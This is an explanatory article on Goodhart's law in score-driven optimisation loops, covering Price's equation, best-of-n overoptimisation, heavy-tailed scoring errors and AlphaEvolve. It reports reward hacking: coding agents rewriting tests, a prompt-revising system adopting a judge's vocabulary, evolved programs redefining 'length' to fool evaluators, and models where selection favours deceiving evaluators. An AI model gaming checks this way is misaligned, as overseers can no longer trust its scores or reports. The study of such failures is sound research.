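# Goodhart's law in automated optimisation loops driven by scores

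## How a score steers an automated loop

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measurement tends to lose its value as a guide once someone uses it to steer the thing it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people know the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

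Goodhart's law arose from the way markets respond to policy, so its first examples involve people who adjust their behaviour to a rule. A measure can fail in the same way inside software, without anyone changing their behaviour. In an automated optimisation loop, one part of the system proposes candidates, another scores them, and the system uses the scores to choose which to keep. Engineers use such loops to train language models, choose among draft answers, improve prompts and let coding agents edit programs unattended. Traits that raise the score become more common, even if the scorer rewards them by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose, or harms it.

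### The parts of the loop

A loop has a generator, which proposes candidates; a scorer, which rates them; and a selector, which uses the ratings to determine what happens to each one. The candidates may be answers, programs, prompts or sequences of actions. Most loops also have a memory that carries the outcome into the next round. Without it, the score affects only the current round's output.

The score stands in for the true goal, which is what the designer wants, because the designer can seldom compute that goal directly. The scorer may be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human preferences) or an LLM judge (a large language model that grades outputs). Each of these leaves out part of the true goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss as compression, in which many different behaviours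 receive the same score. For example, a fabricated argument can score the same as a valid proof.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that compression need not do harm. A scorer that adds the same constant to every candidate's true value gets every score wrong but still ranks the candidates correctly. Harm requires errors that differ between candidates and a selector that acts on those errors.

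Wahi also compares the places where a score can take effect. In training, the score changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The result is a new version of the model, which engineers can store and copy but find hard to interpret. In selection, the weights stay the same, and the score determines which of several outputs the system returns. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. This can exploit a flaw in the scorer within a single call, without any learning. Finally, a score can act through persistent text, by determining which instructions, examples or notes remain in a prompt that the model will see again. Anyone can read such text, but reading it does not reveal how the model will behave. A one-line instruction may change the model's behaviour far more than a long addition does.

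These carriers differ in how far an error spreads. A poor choice among outputs affects one answer, but a misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer that depends on it. Practical systems also use the carriers in sequence. A revised prompt can make a scoring exploit more common, and selection can then amplify it, so a system can adapt to its scorer even with frozen weights. Developers may then train a new model on the selected outputs, which writes the exploit into that model's weights.

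### Why the pressure has a direction

The effect of one round of selection on any trait has an exact formula. Suppose the round begins with a pool of candidates, and let w be the number of copies of a candidate that the selector keeps: 0 if it discards the candidate, 1 if it keeps it once, more if it duplicates it. Let z be any trait with a numerical value, such as length. Before selection the average of the trait is mean(z). After selection each candidate counts w times, so the average becomes mean(wz) / mean(w). The difference between the two is

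change in mean(z) = [mean(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z)] / mean(w) = Cov(w, z) / mean(w).

The expression in square brackets is the definition of covariance. It is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer. If a trait is either present (1) or absent (0), its mean is the share of candidates that have it. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out this application for types of individual in a population.

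Biologists know this formula as the selection part of Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in full and stresses that it applies well outside biology. He also stresses that it is an identity, which follows from the definitions and cannot predict the covariance. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of w against the trait, so selection shifts a trait only if the candidates vary in it and that variation correlates with being kept. When both conditions hold, there is directional pressure, a systematic shift towards whatever correlates with a high score, whether or not anyone intended it.

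The full equation has another term, for changes between a kept candidate and its successors. In a loop, these are the changes the generator makes when it revises what the selector kept, and they can be large. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which systems receive computing resources. Because a successor may have little in common with its parent, average fitness in this model need not rise without further assumptions. The selection term therefore shows which way the selector pushes, and the generator's changes may add to that push or cancel it.

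Training by gradient descent nudges a single set of weights towards a better score, so there is no pool of candidates to copy or discard. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects this to selection among candidates by starting from a spread of parameter values and letting it narrow to a single point. In that limit, the covariance becomes the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, multiplied by a matrix that rescales the step. Frank presents this as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical claim. In training, the counterpart of "the trait that goes with a high score" is the direction in which the score rises.

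To see what the formula implies, suppose a language model has written four answers to a question. Two are correct, and two contain padding (text that adds nothing). The scorer rates padding somewhat too highly.

| Answer | Correct | Padded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0.6 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| C | no | yes | 0.7 |
| D | no | no | 0.2 |

The selector keeps the top two, B and C, so w is 0, 1, 1, 0 and mean(w) is 0.5. For padding, z is also 0, 1, 1, 0. The mean of wz is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the shift is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, which takes the padded share from 50% to 100%. For correctness, z is 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean of wz is 0.25, and the covariance is zero, so the correct share stays at 50%. The average score still rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which would look like progress on a chart.

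No part of this loop represents padding. The selector only compared four scores, and the generator need not have received any of them. Wahi argues more generally that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on the scorer's weakness, even if the optimiser does not represent that weakness. The scorer does favour correctness, rating the correct answer 0.2 above the wrong one when both have padding and 0.4 above when neither has. Selection did not increase correctness because, at this cut-off, whether an answer was kept depended only on its padding.

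Other rules applied to the same four scores give different results.

| Selection rule | Padded share afterwards | Correct share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all four | 50% | 50% |
| Copies in proportion to score | 67% | 62.5% |
| Keep the top three | 67% | 67% |
| Keep the top two | 100% | 50% |
| Keep the top one | 100% | 100% |

As the rule becomes stricter, the padded share never falls, while the correct share rises, falls and rises again. So even if the score correlates with correctness across the whole pool, that isn't enough to predict what a given selector will do. Selection can also make a flaw permanent, because once every surviving answer is padded, later rounds cannot remove the padding unless the generator produces unpadded answers again.

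The covariance does not show what causes it, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes. The scorer may reward padding itself, or it may reward something that accompanies padding, such as a confident tone. Selection makes padding more common in either case. The difference matters when repairing the scorer, because a length penalty would work in the first case but might miss the fault in the second.

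### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

The identity describes a single round for a given pool and does not explain why a score that tracked the goal at first later stops tracking it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimisation. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse, and several may operate in the same loop.

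Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the score equals the true value plus a random error, the candidate with the highest score probably has a high true value and probably also a positive error. Suppose best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring of n equally good candidates, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The winner's expected error is then about 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that with normally distributed errors, this expected error grows without limit as n rises, whereas a softer, randomised selection rule keeps it finite.

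Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call it the easiest of the four to beat, since a Bayesian estimate can shrink high scores back towards typical values. The two positions are closer than they sound, because shrinking removes the predictable gap between the winner's score and its true value but does not always lead to a better choice, and it relies on a prior that fits the world. Simple noise of this kind makes the winner worse than its score suggests but not worse than the average candidate, so it cannot by itself explain the decline in true quality that experimenters have measured when they select hard on a reward model's scores.

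Extremal Goodhart can explain such a decline. The score is reliable in the region where the designer checked it, but optimisation pushes the system out of that region. Wahi constructs a generator with five possible outputs. Three of them make up 96% of what it produces, and their scores of 0, 0.45 and 0.8 nearly match their true values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The other two are rare and score 0.92 and 1.0, though their true values are only 0.4 and 0.1. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. Best-of-n raises this to a peak of about 0.68, at eight candidates by his figures. By a hundred candidates the average has fallen to 0.29, slightly below that of a single draw, and it then sinks towards 0.1 as the output that scores 1.0 is selected more often. That output appears once in 200 draws, so a modest validation sample could easily miss it. Wahi invented these numbers as an illustration, so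 they aren't evidence of how often real scorers have such flaws.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated in ordinary data, but changing the score does not change how well the goal is met. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Wahi reports a case from a production system that revised its own prompts against an LLM judge. One revision raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Presumably, good explanations had tended to use those words, and the new prompt added the words without improving the explanations. This is one observed incident, not a controlled experiment, but the separate measure of precision makes this interpretation fairly secure.

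Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the designer's and whose actions corrupt the measure. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this can happen without a deliberate schemer, because a sufficiently rich search space will contain some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, whoever runs the search. Harris formalises this idea in a model where an AI system's share of resources depends on the sum of its genuine usefulness and its success in deceiving human evaluators. He also assumes that fitness is bounded and that every system has at least some chance of producing a locked copy of itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and selection favours both capability and deception. Harris uses "deception" to mean a trait that raises fitness, and explicitly does not attribute intentions to the programs.

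As a remedy, he suggests allocating resources by performance on a well-defined computational task rather than by human judgement. That would remove the human evaluator as a target, but it would not produce a complete score. Wang and colleagues observe that unit tests and mathematical checkers examine final results, not how a system reached them. They also list rewriting tests among the exploits open to coding agents.

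Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If so, a loop's good behaviour under weak optimisation is only limited evidence that it will behave well under strong optimisation. The order is a conjecture based on how the mechanisms work, and even weak optimisation can do damage. In a variant of Wahi's five-output model, the scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and the true value drops as soon as the selector compares two candidates.

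### Predicting the direction in advance

Price's equation gives the direction of a shift only after someone has measured which candidates the selector keeps. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict that direction before deployment. They adapt an economic model in which an employee with several duties neglects those the employer cannot measure.

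Their main result rests on four assumptions. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than matter. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation. And effort is limited, so that more of it in one place means less elsewhere. The agent need not literally maximise anything, provided its behaviour looks as if it divided a budget this way. Each dimension has a true importance v and, if the evaluation covers it, a weight r in the score. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score, as opposed to the true goal, drives behaviour. The ratio of effective to true importance, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index, is

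λ × r/v + (1 − λ) for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
1 − λ for one that it leaves out.

Dimensions outside the evaluation always have the lowest index. With diminishing returns to effort, they receive less effort than they would under the ideal allocation whenever every dimension gets some, and total true value falls short of the best possible. The predicted direction of the shift in effort, away from whatever the score omits, follows from the assumptions.

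For the dimensions that the evaluation covers, Wang and Huang conclude that an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 too little. This holds less widely than they state, because all dimensions draw on one budget, so the dividing line depends on the other dimensions. For example, suppose three dimensions are equally important, λ is 0.5, two dimensions have score weights of 3 and 1.2, and the third is outside the evaluation. The indices are then 2, 1.1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the shares of effort are 73%, 22% and 5%, against an ideal of one third each. The second dimension gets less than its ideal share even though its index is above 1. Their ranking of dimensions by index also gives the order of effort only when the true weights are equal and effort is equally productive everywhere.

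The model also requires every dimension to have positive true importance. Padding fits the model poorly because the designer does not want any of it, although Wang and Huang use excessive length as an illustration. The covariance in the four-answer example is a better guide for features like padding.

Wang and Huang also show that, for agents with tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools if a sizeable share of tool pairs can interact. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the fraction of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. Their paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so its predictions are not tested there. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, implements a modified index that compares how many evaluation items target each dimension. A dimension that no item targets receives the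 maximum value of 1, which here signals the greatest risk. Because this version measures only coverage, it can flag neglected dimensions but cannot identify which features the score rewards too heavily.

### Access, consequences and number of decisions

Anyone assessing a loop has to consider separately who can read the score, what the score is used to decide, and how many decisions are based on it.

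A generator that can read its scores, or the code that computes them, can tailor its candidates to them. A read restriction is a rule or barrier that hides the score, the scorer or the correct answers from the generator. It prevents this tailoring and may well change which candidates appear, but it does not change how the selector chooses among them. In the four-answer example, no step depended on what the generator could read, and Cov(w, z) contains no term for reading.

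A score exerts pressure only when it is used to choose something, regardless of who can see it. If a score is logged and nobody acts on it, every candidate has the same w, so the covariance between w and every trait is zero and the score exerts no pressure. A secret score still exerts pressure if it is used to choose the answer, the next prompt or the next training set. Provenance tags, which record where a piece of data came from, could in principle mark which later results depended on a score.

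How far a score steers a loop depends as much on the number of rounds as on the size of any one comparison. Researchers measure optimisation pressure by counting the candidates compared, or by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of candidates, and in every round candidates with the feature leave 10% more copies than those without it. If the copies are faithful, the feature reaches 54% of the pool after fifty rounds. A cap of ten rounds would have stopped it at about 2.6%.

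## Picking the best of many answers with a reward model

Best-of-n, here with a reward model as the scorer, is the simplest loop in which a score influences the output. The generator's weights stay fixed, it never receives a score, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. But users see only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so the distribution of answers they see differs from the one the generator samples from.

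### How far selection moves the output

Each answer the generator might write for a prompt has a position u when all of them are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, an answer at the top becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

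KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers the system returns. For the winner of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if two draws never share a score. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n. In the extreme case where every answer gets the same score, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero. With natural logarithms, the bound is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and each further doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats.

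This formula does not depend on the scorer's quality, so if there are no ties, a perfect scorer and one that ranks answers arbitrarily produce the same KL divergence. KL divergence measures selection pressure, but not whether the answers improved.

Drawing more answers makes best-of-n more likely to select a rare exploit. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, and such answers always score highest, best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n draws contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1.6% for n = 16, passes 50% at n = 693, and reaches 63% at n = 1,000.

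This calculation assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that it works on only one prompt in 100 but appears in 10% of the answers to those prompts. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but best-of-16 now returns an exploit on 0.8% of all prompts, and even best-of-1,000 cannot exceed 1%. The average failure rate for single answers is therefore not enough to predict the failure rate after selection.

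### Measuring the decline with a stand-in for human judgement

To find out whether selection helps or harms on balance, researchers need many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true value. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs.

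They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which updates the language model's weights to raise the score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the gold score starts at zero, the curves that fitted best were

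best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at 16 candidates, for example, the formula implies that choosing among about 4,200 would be no better than taking a single draw.

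Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one left the peak at almost the same divergence. With only two sizes to compare, this is weak evidence that stronger generators do not exploit a scorer sooner.

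Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar rise and fall in the gold score. The same KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

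These curves describe the gap between two reward models, not the gap between a reward model and what people want. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked, and Gao and colleagues name the omission of this error as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, the gold model scores that mistake as quality, so the experiment understates the harm. They did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a scorer, so the curves may not apply to models that can.

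Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They wanted to know how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, for which the earlier experiment had found no clean rule. Assuming that true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that a selection rule with divergence K can raise the average true value by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K). For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect scorer would achieve 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight. This limit also explains why the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

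Limited data imposes a second ceiling, which grows only with the square root of log M. That quantity rises from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. In the experiments, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached followed this pattern closely. The fit accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than these percentages suggest. The ceiling does not explain why true quality falls, since the gain would level off with ideal use of the data. The experiment did not include human judges, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

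### Other shapes of the curve

An imperfect score does not always make answer quality rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Wahi's constant offset leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-n returns the answer a perfect scorer would choose, and adding candidates never makes that answer worse. The same is true of any error that preserves the order of answers to the same prompt, even if the offset varies between prompts. This no longer holds if the system compares scores across prompts or accepts every answer above a fixed threshold.

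*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true value can change as selection becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper uses "reward hacking" only for a rise followed by a fall, and calls the reverse "reward grokking". It also states a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If the theorem holds, a developer who saw expected quality rise and then fall would know that even stronger selection would not improve on the peak.

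The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too broad. Suppose an answer's true value is 1 if its score falls in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value under best-of-n is then 0.5^n + 0.99^n − 0.9^n.

| Candidates compared | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

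The curve falls, rises and falls again. A developer who tested at most three candidates would reject selection altogether, and one who stopped at 25 would miss the later collapse. The theorem's conclusion does hold with the extra condition that the answers' true value changes direction at most once from the lowest score to the highest. A reward model with separate flaws at different score levels may not meet this condition.

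### Why the tails of the scoring error matter

Several researchers predict which shape will occur by writing the score as the true value plus an error and asking what a very high score implies about each part. Their results concern answers that score above a high threshold, but they also apply to best-of-n because, given the runner-up's score, the winner has the same distribution as a single random answer that beat that score. The runner-up's score is therefore the threshold, and it rises as n grows.

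In the mildest case the true value and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value then exceeds its average by

(score − average score) × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)].

If the true value and the noise have equal variance, on average half of the winning score's lead over the mean is real. With 100 candidates, the winning score is on average 3.55σ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the true value. The real gain is 1.77σ, which is 71% of the 2.51σ that a perfect scorer would achieve, and adding candidates always increases the expected gain. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

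The outcome changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When quality and error are both light-tailed, both usually contribute to a very high score. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one extreme error, so it gives almost no information about quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two contrasting results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected answers returns to the average without selection as the selection threshold rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers grows without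 limit.

A score can look good before this happens. Suppose the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)³. The score and the true value then have a correlation of 0.96.

| Answers selected by score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

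El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain the fall in true value in this family of cases. An answer with a low true value needs a larger error than a good answer does to clear a high threshold. With this kind of error, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed that size. The worst of the selected answers therefore tend to have the highest scores. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14%, roughly best-of-seven. For log-normal errors, their numerical results show the true value rising, falling and rising again, which is another sign that a curve can turn more than once, though they caution that the computation may be unreliable.

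In all of these cases the error is independent of the true value, so strong selection can erase the gain but cannot push the average true value below its starting point. If the error depends on the true value, the average can fall below that point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, so a designer who checked only the mean and variance would see nothing wrong. But the error has its heaviest tail where the true value is lowest, and the average true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

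Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes by where the true value ends up. In the benign form, the score loses its correlation with the goal among the top candidates, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. (The 2024 paper had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top candidates, which is a less severe condition.)

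They show that jointly normal values and errors give the benign form whenever the true value varies more than the error, even if the two depend on each other. Vanishing correlation among the top candidates therefore does not prove harm. Their example of the strong form combines a heavy-tailed error with a true value that tends to be low where the error is large. In that example, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, the opposite of what the independent cases would suggest. Predicting harm therefore requires knowing which answers have the large errors, as well as the shape of the error's tail.

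The available measurements of reward models are fairly reassuring because they suggest that the scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.03 in average score, far less than ordinary selection gains at that divergence. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true quality.

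Kwa and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed scores, a model can raise its average score by any amount without improving the true value, however small the KL divergence is kept. To raise the average by c, the model produces scores above some huge value t with probability c/t. The divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as t grows. Best-of-n cannot make such a targeted change, because n fixes how much it multiplies each answer's probability. Reinforcement learning could in principle, but they think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence.

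They note that a bounded score, such as a mark out of ten, rules out this catastrophe. It still allows the rare exploit described earlier, which only requires an answer to get the top mark despite having a low true value.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They argue from the theorems and present no new measurements of scoring errors. The successful forecast by Gao and colleagues shows that the decline can be predictable, but they needed a gold score to fit, which a designer doesn't have when the true goal cannot be computed.

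### Scores that no optimiser can exploit

A constant offset is harmless however hard the system optimises, and a designer might hope to find more useful scores with the same property. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a score and a true goal as hackable on a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected score can never lower the expected true value.

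One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the score and the true value never rank two fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders. But they can do so if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 90% of the time, and no rooms the other 10%, has an expected score and an expected true value of 1.8. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen has a lower score, 1, but a higher true value, 2.

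The main theorem extends this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that every action probability can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a score and a goal are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short for policies that may depend on the past. Mixing the best policy with the worst in varying proportions gives a continuous scale from the lowest value to the highest. Any other policy has the same score as one mixture and the same true value as one mixture. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture between them ranks above the policy by one measure and below it by the other. Unhackability rules this out, so the two mixtures must always be the same, and the score and the goal rank all policies identically.

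The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It proves that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that an optimiser will find it. The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high true value, which a search for high scores may never find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict.

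They also prove that the result is different for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, there is an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. Best-of-n with a fixed generator, a fixed scorer and a cap on n gives such a finite set, with one policy for each permitted n. An imperfect score is unhackable on that set if the expected true value never falls as n rises to the cap. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model meets this condition. With the one-in-1,000 exploit, a cap of 16 could meet it if better answers in the other 98.4% of cases outweighed the exploits at every increase in n. The condition is much harder to meet with a cap of 1,000, where 63% of the returned answers are exploits.

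## Evolving programs by score

Best-of-n starts over with every prompt, but when a loop evolves programs, a candidate that scores well becomes the parent of later candidates, which copy most of its features. A flaw that the scorer rewards can therefore build up over generations, even if each generation adds only a little.

### Laboratories that never cheat

A simulation of competing research laboratories shows this build-up without anyone trying to raise the score. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled 100 laboratories whose success depends on how much they publish. Each laboratory has a power W, the probability that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true, and an effort e between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods. Rigour takes time, so in each time step a laboratory starts a study with probability

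1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e.

If the hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability

W / [1 + (1 − W) × e].

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. All laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

After each step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten at random again, and the one with the highest accumulated pay-off produces a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, with a 1% chance of a small change in any trait that the experimenters allow to vary. Changes in effort follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so they are as likely to raise effort as to lower it. No laboratory cheats or adjusts its methods in response to the rewards.

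When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose. Their formulas show why:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | True discoveries per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

A laboratory with the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as much as one at the starting level. It makes more true discoveries because it works faster, but it also makes 21 times as many false ones. Effort can fall to this level in small steps. Lowering it from 75 to 74 raises expected output by only 0.6%, but the successor starts from 74, and its own successors can go lower. The changes themselves are not biased towards lower effort, so the decline comes from selection.

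Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication would stop the decline. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. In another simulation the replication rate was supposed to evolve, but a coding error made every laboratory keep using the initial rate, as they explained in a correction (Smaldino and McElreath, 2023). They maintain that their conclusions stand. The error could not have affected the runs with a fixed rate, because the initial and current rates were the same. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* reports that new code reproduced the original decline.

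The model assumes that less rigour means more papers and that journals reject negative results. It therefore proves only that these conditions can lead to a decline, not that one has occurred in science. For evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and had not improved over six decades. They call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

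### How AlphaEvolve breeds programs

The laboratories change at random. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, a language model writes the changes, and its prompt includes earlier programs and their scores. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, an open-source system based on the same design, describe the loop as follows:

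1. A database stores programs from earlier rounds, favouring high scores and variety.
2. The system draws a parent from the database, along with other programs for reference.
3. It combines the problem description, these programs and their scores into a prompt.
4. A language model proposes edits to the parent, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
5. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
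6. The new program enters the database with its score. If the database is full, the system deletes some programs, based on measures such as score and diversity.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search procedures instead of programs that build a mathematical object directly. Each procedure gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Later procedures therefore inherit both code and a starting object. If the evaluator gave an invalid object a high score, later procedures would start from that object even if their own code had no flaw.

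### Exploits that users found

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but does not count the cases. In one experiment, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. During earlier internal use, some programs returned an unexpected data type that caused the evaluator to wrongly give a high score.

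Protecting the evaluation function from edits does not prevent exploits like these. The evaluator has to inspect whatever the candidate returns, and if that object has its own definition of length, an unmodified evaluator can still get the wrong answer.

Georgiev and colleagues also found loopholes in the mathematics. For example, an evaluator that needs to confirm that a function is positive everywhere may check it only at selected points, so a function that dips below zero between them can pass. When a scorer relied on cheap language models, the search also exploited their unreliable answers.

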